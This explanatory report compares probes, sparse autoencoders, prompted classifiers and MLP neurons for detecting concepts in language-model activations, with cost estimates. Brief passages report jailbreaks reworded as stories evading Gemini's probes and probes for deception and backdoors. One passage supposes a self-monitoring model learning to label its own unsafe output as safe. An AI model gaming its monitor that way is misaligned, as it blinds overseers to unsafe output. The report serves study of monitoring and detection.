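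Kramár and colleagues report that the Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, with a similar overall error. Passing fewer than 10% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but these are not secure against determined attackers. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the short-window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

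Probes can also check an answer while the model is writing it. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token and give each name, date or citation the score of its highest-scoring token. On Llama-3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for long factual answers and 0.86 for answers to questions from a medical benchmark used only for testing. The best of three methods based on the model's own uncertainty reached 0.76 and 0.67, respectively. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe detected 58% of the made-up details in the medical answers.

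Training small low-rank updates to the model together with the probe raised this to 68%, but such updates can change the model's answers. The researchers limited the change by penalising differences from the original model's predictions. They still consider the method too unreliable for real use. In a test on short factual questions, the model declined to answer whenever a score was too high. Meaningfully reducing wrong answers this way also removed about half of the correct ones.

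## How probes and sparse autoencoders compare on the same detection tasks

An SAE can save a team labelling work only if its latents detect a concept about as well as a probe would. Several groups have compared the two on the same labelled data since 2024, and the probes usually performed better. SAE-based classifiers compared best with probes that used only the last token of a text, but they lost much of their advantage when the probes used the other tokens too.

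### What SAE probes add to ordinary classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from seemingly easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to seemingly hard ones, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. The texts were 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and each classifier used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1 8B, using SAEs from Llama Scope.

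The SAE classifiers were k-sparse probes that used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

With this many classifiers, some SAE probe will have the best test score on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the available classifiers. For each task, they picked the classifier with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on a separate test set. They did this once with the ordinary classifiers alone and once with the SAE probes added, then compared the two test scores. For example, if the best ordinary classifier scores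 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUROC.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This did not surprise the researchers, because an ordinary probe with plenty of data can find a good direction without an SAE. They expected SAEs to help when labels are few or poor, since a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to overfit the training set. The table shows the four harder conditions they tried.

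| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Ordinary classifiers with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Ordinary classifiers with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain at any error rate |
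| Unfamiliar text | 8 tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so could not be used to choose a method. In the other conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, so a practitioner would often have chosen them but gained nothing on average.

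The result for scarce data matters most for cost because the earlier break-even calculation assumed that choosing a latent takes far fewer labels than training a probe. These tests give little support for that assumption.

Wider dictionaries made little difference to these scores, but SAEs with more active latents per token did better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. A team that wants an SAE for tasks like these therefore has little reason to pay for a wide one, although an average over 113 mostly familiar concepts is weak evidence about rare ones.

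### Concepts taken from the SAE's own descriptions

An SAE may lack a latent for a task that was defined without reference to it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by taking its concepts, 500 at a time, from descriptions that a language model had written for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to detect it. The paper tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

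GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote texts that expressed each concept. The training set had 144 examples, half of them positive, and the test set had about 72. The test set also included near misses that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a near miss could be a text about savings banks. The table gives the average AUROC over the four layers.

| Detector | Labelled examples per concept | AUROC |
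|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 144 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both detection and steering | 144 | 0.938 |
| Prompted language model | None | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 144 | 0.917 |
| Word-count classifier | 144 | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | None | 0.695 |

The differences among the top three methods are not statistically significant. The lowest-scoring method, which chose sparse autoencoder latents by their published descriptions, trails far behind, and most of that gap comes from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent by its performance on the training examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the best method. The dictionaries usually contained a useful latent, but choosing by description often selected a different one. Wu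 and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Choosing the latent this way takes as many labels as training a probe, though, and the latent still performs slightly worse than the probe and barely better than counting words. The high word-count score suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to identify many of the synthetic texts, so the benchmark may understate a probe's advantage on harder data.

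Balanced test sets can make a detector look better than it is, so Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1% of the examples positive. The methods ranked in much the same order. Plain SAE latents still performed poorly, even though they are meant to activate rarely.

Each labeled example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent. At that price, the team's $20 SAE would have to replace the labels for more than 2,300 concepts to recover its cost, even if every concept had a latent that the team could find without labels. Wu and colleagues also generated training data for all 16,000 or so concepts in one set of descriptions, which would cost at most about $140 at the same rate. Detecting requests for medical advice would probably require more expensive data, because these training sets contained no near misses.

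### Harmful requests in unfamiliar text

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test they had expected to favour SAEs. The task was to recognise harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests unlike those in the training data. They reasoned that a probe on a few meaningful latents would learn the concept itself, while a dense probe, which uses every entry of the activation, would also learn accidental patterns that don't carry over to new text.

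The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar test set came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

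The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A k-sparse probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but it was clearly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had predicted it would do better.

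The researchers suspected that their SAEs were at fault. The original chat SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on web text in the chat format, but never on the model's own answers. Fine-tuning them on real conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs only on conversations worked about as well. Adding the harmful requests themselves to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. The training text therefore explains part of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

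This test could not have shown that SAEs are better, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. The team should not expect its own probe to score that high. The probes for malicious requests in *False Sense of Security* failed badly once the test controlled for trigger words. Smith and colleagues had also used an SAE to help clean their data before the test. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such differences in format probably helped the dense probe as well. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

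One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks shows how a latent can fail on unfamiliar text. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but gave no indication that it would fail in French. A team that chooses a latent for medical requests from English examples should therefore test it separately in every language its users write in.

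Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Wu and colleagues at Stanford reached a similar ranking with different data, so the outcome is less likely to depend on one group's choices.

### Reading every token

The most favourable early result for SAEs came from Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers on SAE latents slightly outperformed classifiers on raw activations at detecting misuse related to biology. Before training the classifiers, they took the maximum over all tokens of each latent and each entry of the raw activations, so a latent that fired only once in the text still counted.

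Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens is unfair to raw activations, because a single entry has no particular meaning. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the concept lies along w = (1, −1). The first token scores 4, a clear positive. The entry-wise maximum is (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0. SAE latents have separate meanings and are usually zero, so their maxima still show which latents fired.

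Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much it matters which tokens the classifiers use, on a random selection of their tasks. When every classifier used only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of the tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use maxima over all tokens but the ordinary probes still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes included attention probes and both sides could use either one token or all of them. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with probes that used less of the text.

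The OpenAI study by Tillman and Mossing is more favourable to SAEs. They tested detectors on GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, with training sets of different sizes. The SAE had about 524,000 latents. The classifier used the 1,000 that differed most between the classes, taking each one's maximum activation across the tokens. It generally beat a plain probe on the last token, except on film reviews.

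The prompted probe, which reads the last token after an added question, did best when there were few labels. With many labels, it performed about as well as the SAE classifier. Combining the two brought no substantial improvement.

Film reviews were an exception, where the SAE classifier did worse than the plain probe when there were few labels. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token carries most of the sentiment, so the other tokens add mainly noise. A version that used the SAE only at the last token did better.

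They also trained classifiers on English and tested them on other languages, and trained classifiers on single messages and tested them on whole conversations. For a given score on familiar text, the SAE classifier did worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar text in two of four comparisons. The prompted probe did as well or better in all four. The comparisons didn't include an attention probe, so these results don't show that an SAE beats a raw-activation probe that reads the whole text.

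Training an SAE of this size on the team's 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $6,400 by the earlier estimate, but using it afterwards costs almost nothing if the model is already running. A prompted probe has no such upfront cost, but the model has to process each message a second time, with the extra question. Tillman and Mossing got the best results about three-quarters of the way through the model, and running the team's model to that depth takes 12 billion FLOPs per token. This adds about 9 H100-hours, or $17.50, a day for a million daily messages of 1,000 tokens each and a 40-token question, so the SAE would take a year to become cheaper.

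Monitoring several concepts doesn't have to multiply that computation. If the question comes after the message, the model can process the message once and then process each question separately. With a 1,000-token message and ten 40-token questions, that comes to 1,400 tokens. If the prompt names the concept before the message, the model has to reprocess the message for each concept, which takes more than 10,000 tokens. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, asking only after the message worked almost as well as naming the concept first.

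### Why a few latents do worse than the whole activation

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can make the information in the activation easier to use, because each latent has a threshold and a linear probe does not. But the small neural networks and decision trees in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison can also learn thresholds, and they work from the complete activation.

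The SAE also loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. If e is the difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, a probe's score splits into two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

A classifier given only the reconstruction cannot use the second part. In the earlier worked example, with x = (1.3, 1.5, 1.0), the SAE kept two latents and dropped the one with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). A probe along that direction scores 0.14 on the activation and exactly zero on the reconstruction, so if the concept lies along that direction, the reconstruction no longer contains it.

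Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training dense probes on the reconstructions. With the original SAEs, the probes' performance fell by 0.002 on new examples of a familiar kind and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the fine-tuned SAEs, it fell by 0.002 and 0.039. These probes could read the whole reconstruction, so the drop was not caused by restricting a classifier to a few latents. Familiar examples may contain enough redundant cues that losing some does little harm, while unfamiliar jailbreaks may contain fewer.

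Reconstruction can be much more complete in smaller models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with about 1,000 latents on a physics model whose activations have only 256 entries. It explained 99.4% of the variation, compared with 65 to 72% for the SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1 8B. Yet the part of the model that predicts where a neutrino came from used almost none of the latents that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could match to physical concepts, and removing those latents left the predictions nearly unchanged. Even when reconstruction is almost perfect, a latent can detect something accurately without the model relying on it for a given task.

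A concept may also be spread over many latents. Suppose each of k independent latents separates positive from negative texts by δ standard deviations. Adding them up gives a separation of δ√k. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier has

AUROC = Φ(δ√k / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. With δ = 0.5, one latent has an AUROC of 0.64. Five latents reach 0.79, 16 reach 0.92 and 64 reach 0.998. Real latents are neither independent nor bell-shaped, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they explain why a classifier with few latents can do badly even when the dictionary as a whole contains the concept.

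In 2026, classifiers limited to a few latents still performed well below those using raw activations, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 against about 0.93. Some concepts need few latents, though. Tillman and Mossing got competitive results with just ten when detecting harassment, provided they had plenty of labels.

Smith and colleagues are unsure why harmful intent was so hard for their SAEs. The model may not represent it as a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents. The labels also depend on what the people who wrote the rules consider harmful, though that makes it surprising that a linear probe generalised so well. Alternatively, the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. A misleading pattern in the data can also have its own clean latent, so restricting a probe to a few latents does not necessarily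 make it use the right ones. The researchers guess that several of these causes contribute.

### Detectors that need only the text

For many concepts, the team may not need activations. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, a language model rated how strongly each text expressed the concept. It needed no labelled examples and had an AUROC of 0.929, which was 0.013 below the best activation-based method.

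Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained the content in question, and scored the passage by how much more likely the model was to answer "Yes" than "No". This was hard to beat with few labels, but both kinds of probe and the SAE classifier could do better given enough training examples. Adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and on harassment and violence it tended to make the answers worse. The researchers put little effort into wording their prompts and did not let the model reason before answering, so they consider their figures for prompting pessimistic.

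A small text classifier can also be a good choice. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned for the purpose, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. This evidence is informal, and the small model was trained on a different, larger dataset, but it suggests that the team should fine-tune a small classifier on its labelled medical examples before deciding that it needs activations. Such a classifier also works with closed models, where outsiders can't use probes or SAEs.

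Activations helped most when the text alone contained few clues. All the probing methods were substantially better at detecting wrong answers to factual questions than asking GPT-4o. A fluent answer with a wrong date looks much like one with the right date, but the model's activations may still differ between them. Requests for medical advice can be recognized from the text itself, so a text classifier is at less of a disadvantage on that task.

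Prompting has another weakness when a model monitors itself. Tillman and Mossing warn that the model might learn to label its own unsafe output as safe, and that the monitoring question could trigger this behaviour, though they see no sign of it in their results so far. A plain probe can't trigger it, because using one doesn't involve asking the model a question.

### Objections to the comparisons

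Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the ordinary classifiers did best there. This choice favours those classifiers, since some concepts may have their clearest latent at another layer. However, it is unlikely to explain the whole result. Wu and colleagues tested four layers in two models, and the best latent chosen with labels scored below the difference of means at every layer.

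Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, raised a more basic objection when discussing the Google DeepMind results. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier on a few latents might still generalise no better than a dense probe. The experiments would then test whether classifiers should depend on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

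One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that such a large gap implies the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He also said he was pessimistic because of failures at several tasks, including attempts to remove knowledge from models. This disagreement matters little to a team that only wants a detector, because the probe is better whether the problem is SAEs or the idea of using few concepts.

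Marks thinks it would be fairer to let people choose the latents. In earlier work, he and his colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had been trained on data in which gender was a misleading cue. They identified latents related to gender and removed them, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Few other methods can do this. But a later test showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases.

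The Google DeepMind test did not include human selection of latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with a language model on three tasks with unfamiliar test texts. They had OpenAI's o1 read the descriptions of eight latents and rank them by relevance to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top latent raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 compared with using all eight. These gains are small compared with what the SAE probes lost on unfamiliar text. A latent can be relevant to the task and still fail on new text, as the "living room" latent did.

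Another argument for SAEs is that they are easier to inspect. In Anthropic's 2024 few-example comparison, probe directions were harder to interpret and steer with than SAE latents. Wu and colleagues' steering results only partly agree. They scored steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well the answers expressed the concept while staying fluent and relevant. SAE latents averaged 0.165 and linear probes 0.098, but the difference of class means reached 0.239. Telling the model what to do scored far higher, at 0.894. A team that wants both to detect and to steer should therefore try the difference of means before concluding that it needs an SAE.

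Inspecting latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues find mistakes in their data. In the task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that seemed to fire mainly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. This led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They found the same clue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. On the team's model, that check would take about a minute and cost 3 cents.

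They found one case in which a latent had a clear advantage. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences alone, a single latent agreed with the language models more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. This is probably because the latent's direction was learned without labels, so errors in them did not affect it. On the full test set, all three were about equally accurate. If the team suspects that many of its labels are wrong, comparing them with a relevant latent is an easy way to find examples worth checking.

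### How the laboratories responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of basic SAE research in March 2025. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but they thought the field had probably invested too much in them and no longer expected them to transform interpretability. They also suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, since a tool that gives only a partial view of a model may not justify a large upfront cost.

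In December 2025, several of the same researchers published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described a broader change in their team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and checking progress with measurable tasks. Google DeepMind also released the larger Gemma Scope 2 suite that month. The release is compatible with the change, because a finished suite can help outside researchers explore models even if the company no longer puts much effort into improving the method. Google uses probes to monitor its own products.

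Anthropic has kept working on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include early results on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, a variant studied in its fellowship programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause.

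Lindsey says one reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only its text may therefore miss more of what it is doing, which makes detectors that read activations more urgent, whether they use probes or SAEs.

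## Finding unlabelled concepts without training a sparse autoencoder

The comparisons between probes and SAEs all started with a concept that was already named. Suppose instead that users have rated 100,000 of the team's medical answers as good or bad, and the team wants to know what the bad ones have in common. A probe could learn to predict the ratings, but the team would still have to work out what the probe responds to. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts to compare with the ratings. Several methods that need less compute can also suggest candidates, and some need no training.

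### The argument for SAEs in discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs can be powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts even if they are poor tools for acting on known ones. In detection and steering, researchers choose a concept and measure how well a method handles it. In discovery, they choose only a criterion, such as a link to bad ratings, and the method has to find a concept that meets it. The concept may be an ordinary one, such as surprise, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

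The main evidence comes from earlier work by Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses from large collections of text. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, and an SAE learns to reconstruct these vectors. The researchers select the latents that best predict a target, such as engagement with news headlines or the partisanship of speeches in the US Congress. A language model then compares texts where a latent is high with texts where it is low and describes the difference, giving hypotheses such as "headlines that mention protests receive more engagement".

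Movva and colleagues compared the SAE method with four alternatives: selecting entries of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, and counts of short phrases. The SAE method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than any of them, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers later applied the method to the human judgments that companies use to train chat models, and found that the judges often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

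An unreliable latent does less harm here than in a detector, because the team only needs it to suggest a concept. A latent that fires on only half of the relevant answers can still lead to the right hypothesis. People or a language model can then mark which answers contain the concept, so that the team can test its link to the ratings directly. This test should use answers that played no part in choosing the latents. At $10 per million tokens, asking a language model about 20 concepts in 2,000 answers costs about $10, if each answer takes 500 tokens including the questions. With 20 tests at the usual 5% level, one false hypothesis would pass by chance on average, so the team should require a significance level of 0.25% for each.

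The SAEs in this evidence also take very little compute to train, because they are trained on one vector per text instead of one per token. With embeddings of 1,536 numbers and 1,024 latents, 100 passes over the team's 100,000 answers take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or half a second on an H100. The results therefore support training small SAEs on embeddings, but they don't show that a team needs a wide dictionary for its model's residual stream.

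Peng and colleagues' other main example does require the model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, they found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that later ended the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme before it writes the line, and they confirmed this by changing the latents in further experiments. An embedding of the first line would be unlikely to reveal the plan, because "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the text.

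Some researchers question whether discovery justifies the cost of training an SAE. In the online discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, one of the company's researchers compared SAEs to clustering and other standard ways of finding patterns without labels. He wrote that SAEs could still generate hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they did so better than techniques that have no large upfront cost or don't need a model's activations. Marks replied that he had always treated SAEs as a kind of fancy clustering. He attributes about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and a larger share to overseeing a model's reasoning where no labelled data can isolate the part that matters.

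### Clusters, components and differences

If SAEs resemble clustering, the team can start with clustering. Recording one averaged activation for each of its 100,000 answers, at 200 tokens per answer, takes about 7 minutes on the H100 and costs 22 cents. The activations take up 0.8 GB, and the statistical methods below take only seconds more to run.

K-means clustering chooses K centres and assigns every activation to the nearest one, so as to minimise

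sum over all activations of ‖x − μ(x)‖²

where μ(x) is the centre nearest to x. The team can then compare the share of bad ratings in each cluster with the overall share and read some answers from the worst clusters. This is like an SAE in which exactly one latent is active at a time and its value is always 1.

Assigning each text to a single cluster works badly when concepts combine. An answer may be in Spanish, concern a child and recommend a drug. An SAE can represent it with three latents, but k-means must put it in one cluster. Covering every combination of ten such yes-or-no concepts takes up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters, whereas an SAE could do it with ten latents. If users dislike answers that recommend drugs, those answers may be spread over hundreds of clusters, each with too few examples to reveal the pattern. This may be one reason why topic models, which also sort texts by theme,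 did worse in the tests by Movva and colleagues. Clustering can be enough for finding text that is merely unusual. For example, a Gaussian mixture model, which is a form of clustering, matched Chen and colleagues' SAE at spotting unsafe responses.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions instead of groups. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model represents two equally common features, rarely active together, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first component is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two directions, so it responds equally to both features. The second is about (0.45, −0.89), onto which the first feature projects positively and the second negatively. An SAE with two latents could learn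 the two original directions.

PCA also ranks directions by variation, so a rare concept comes far down the list even if it matters a lot to users. Activations with 4,096 entries have at most 4,096 components. These components may still be useful for changing what a model does. A participant in the same discussion as Marks recalled experiments from 2023 in which directions from PCA and similar methods predicted labels less well than probes but were quite good for steering. Those experiments did not include SAEs.

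The difference of class means uses the ratings directly. The team takes the difference between the mean activations of the badly rated and well-rated answers, then reads the answers that score highest along that direction. The method needs two groups to compare, but no named concept. The groups could also be the same texts run through the model before and after fine-tuning.

This method is limited to finding one direction. If users dislike some answers for refusing to help, others for being too long and others for giving a wrong dose, the difference of means mixes all three causes. The team could separate them by clustering the badly rated answers and then comparing each cluster with well-rated answers to similar questions. It can check the resulting hypotheses as it would those from an SAE, by having the answers marked for each concept.

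### Reading the model's own neurons

A transformer already contains a large set of units that a team could search, namely the neurons in its MLPs. In most recent models, a neuron reads its input x along two directions, g and u, and has the value

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is the neuron's value and w is a fixed direction. The SiLU part works as a gate. If u·x = 2, the neuron's value is 5.7 when g·x = 3 but only −0.3 when g·x = −3. When the gate is open and u·x is negative, the value can be strongly negative, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately. Llama-3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

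In 2023, most researchers considered such neurons unreadable. When Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, the median score was 0. An OpenAI project could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. The essay, which Goodfire published in October 2026, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

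Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that gradually come to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. He also warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one thing.

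The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested three claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The first is that few neurons matter for any one token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The second is that most neurons have either a single role or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. To establish this, the researchers looked at which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, instead of only comparing the texts on which it fires.

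The third claim is that short descriptions can predict what neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers gave to another language model. Using the description, that model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It also predicted the neuron's values token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted values, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Given only the descriptions, a model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

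Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they use neurons alone to trace how a model produces its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the evangelist John. In both cases its output promotes the word "John", which links these otherwise dissimilar inputs. An existing automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

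### What neurons cost and what they have found

If neurons are this readable, the team doesn't need a second network, because the model already computes the neurons' values whenever it processes text. Running 10 million tokens through all 32 layers takes about 7 minutes and costs 22 cents. Storing every value would take 9.2 TB, but the team only needs to keep the 20 or so passages where each pole is strongest.

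Describing neurons costs much more than recording them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE latents from GPT-2 with a simple automated method would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A specialised system that writes several descriptions and keeps the best costs about 4.6 cents per neuron. An agent that forms a guess, writes test sentences, tries steering and revises its description has cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per SAE latent. The table applies these rates to Llama-3.1 8B, assuming one description per neuron. Describing both poles of each neuron separately could double these costs.

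| Method | Per description | All 458,752 neurons | 50 selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple automated method | $0.0009 to $0.006 | $400 to $2,600 | Under $1 |
| Specialised system, best of several | $0.046 | $21,000 | $2.30 |
| Agent with its own experiments | $0.39 to $1.70 | $179,000 to $780,000 | $20 to $85 |

A small team should therefore select neurons before describing them. It could compare each pole's average value on badly rated and well-rated answers, keep the 50 poles with the largest differences, and have an agent study only those. Even if none of the about 917,000 poles were related to the ratings, about 900 would pass a test at the 0.1% level by chance, so the team should confirm the differences on answers it didn't use for the selection. It can also switch a neuron off to see whether the model's answers change.

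When a neuron has several roles, a single description may blur them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to sort the passages that activate a neuron into clusters and describe each cluster separately. One neuron, for example, responded both to causes and to a particular use of prepositions. The paper tests the method on Llama-3.1 8B and two smaller models, so the team could apply it directly.

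In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap applied neurons to safety problems. They selected neurons by their descriptions, their most activating passages and their outputs, without training anything. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples. For discovery, they compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, that researchers had deliberately trained into models. It also suggested that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from models hide the knowledge instead.

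### How strong the neuron evidence is

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% leaves out the shared expert. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends a token to a few selected experts and to a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and all the neurons in the shared expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model therefore kept about 18% of its active neurons. However, when all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough for the same loss, so this objection only somewhat weakens the result.

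The result also depends on the model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Since Llama-3.1 8B is dense, these families are a better guide for the team than Goodfire's mixture-of-experts model.

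In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer for every token, while a typical Gemma Scope 2 SAE has 30 to 60 active latents. This comparison favours SAEs too much, because their reconstructions lose information that may matter to the model's predictions. Even so, someone trying to understand one answer would have far more neurons than latents to look through, and would need a good way to rank the neurons.

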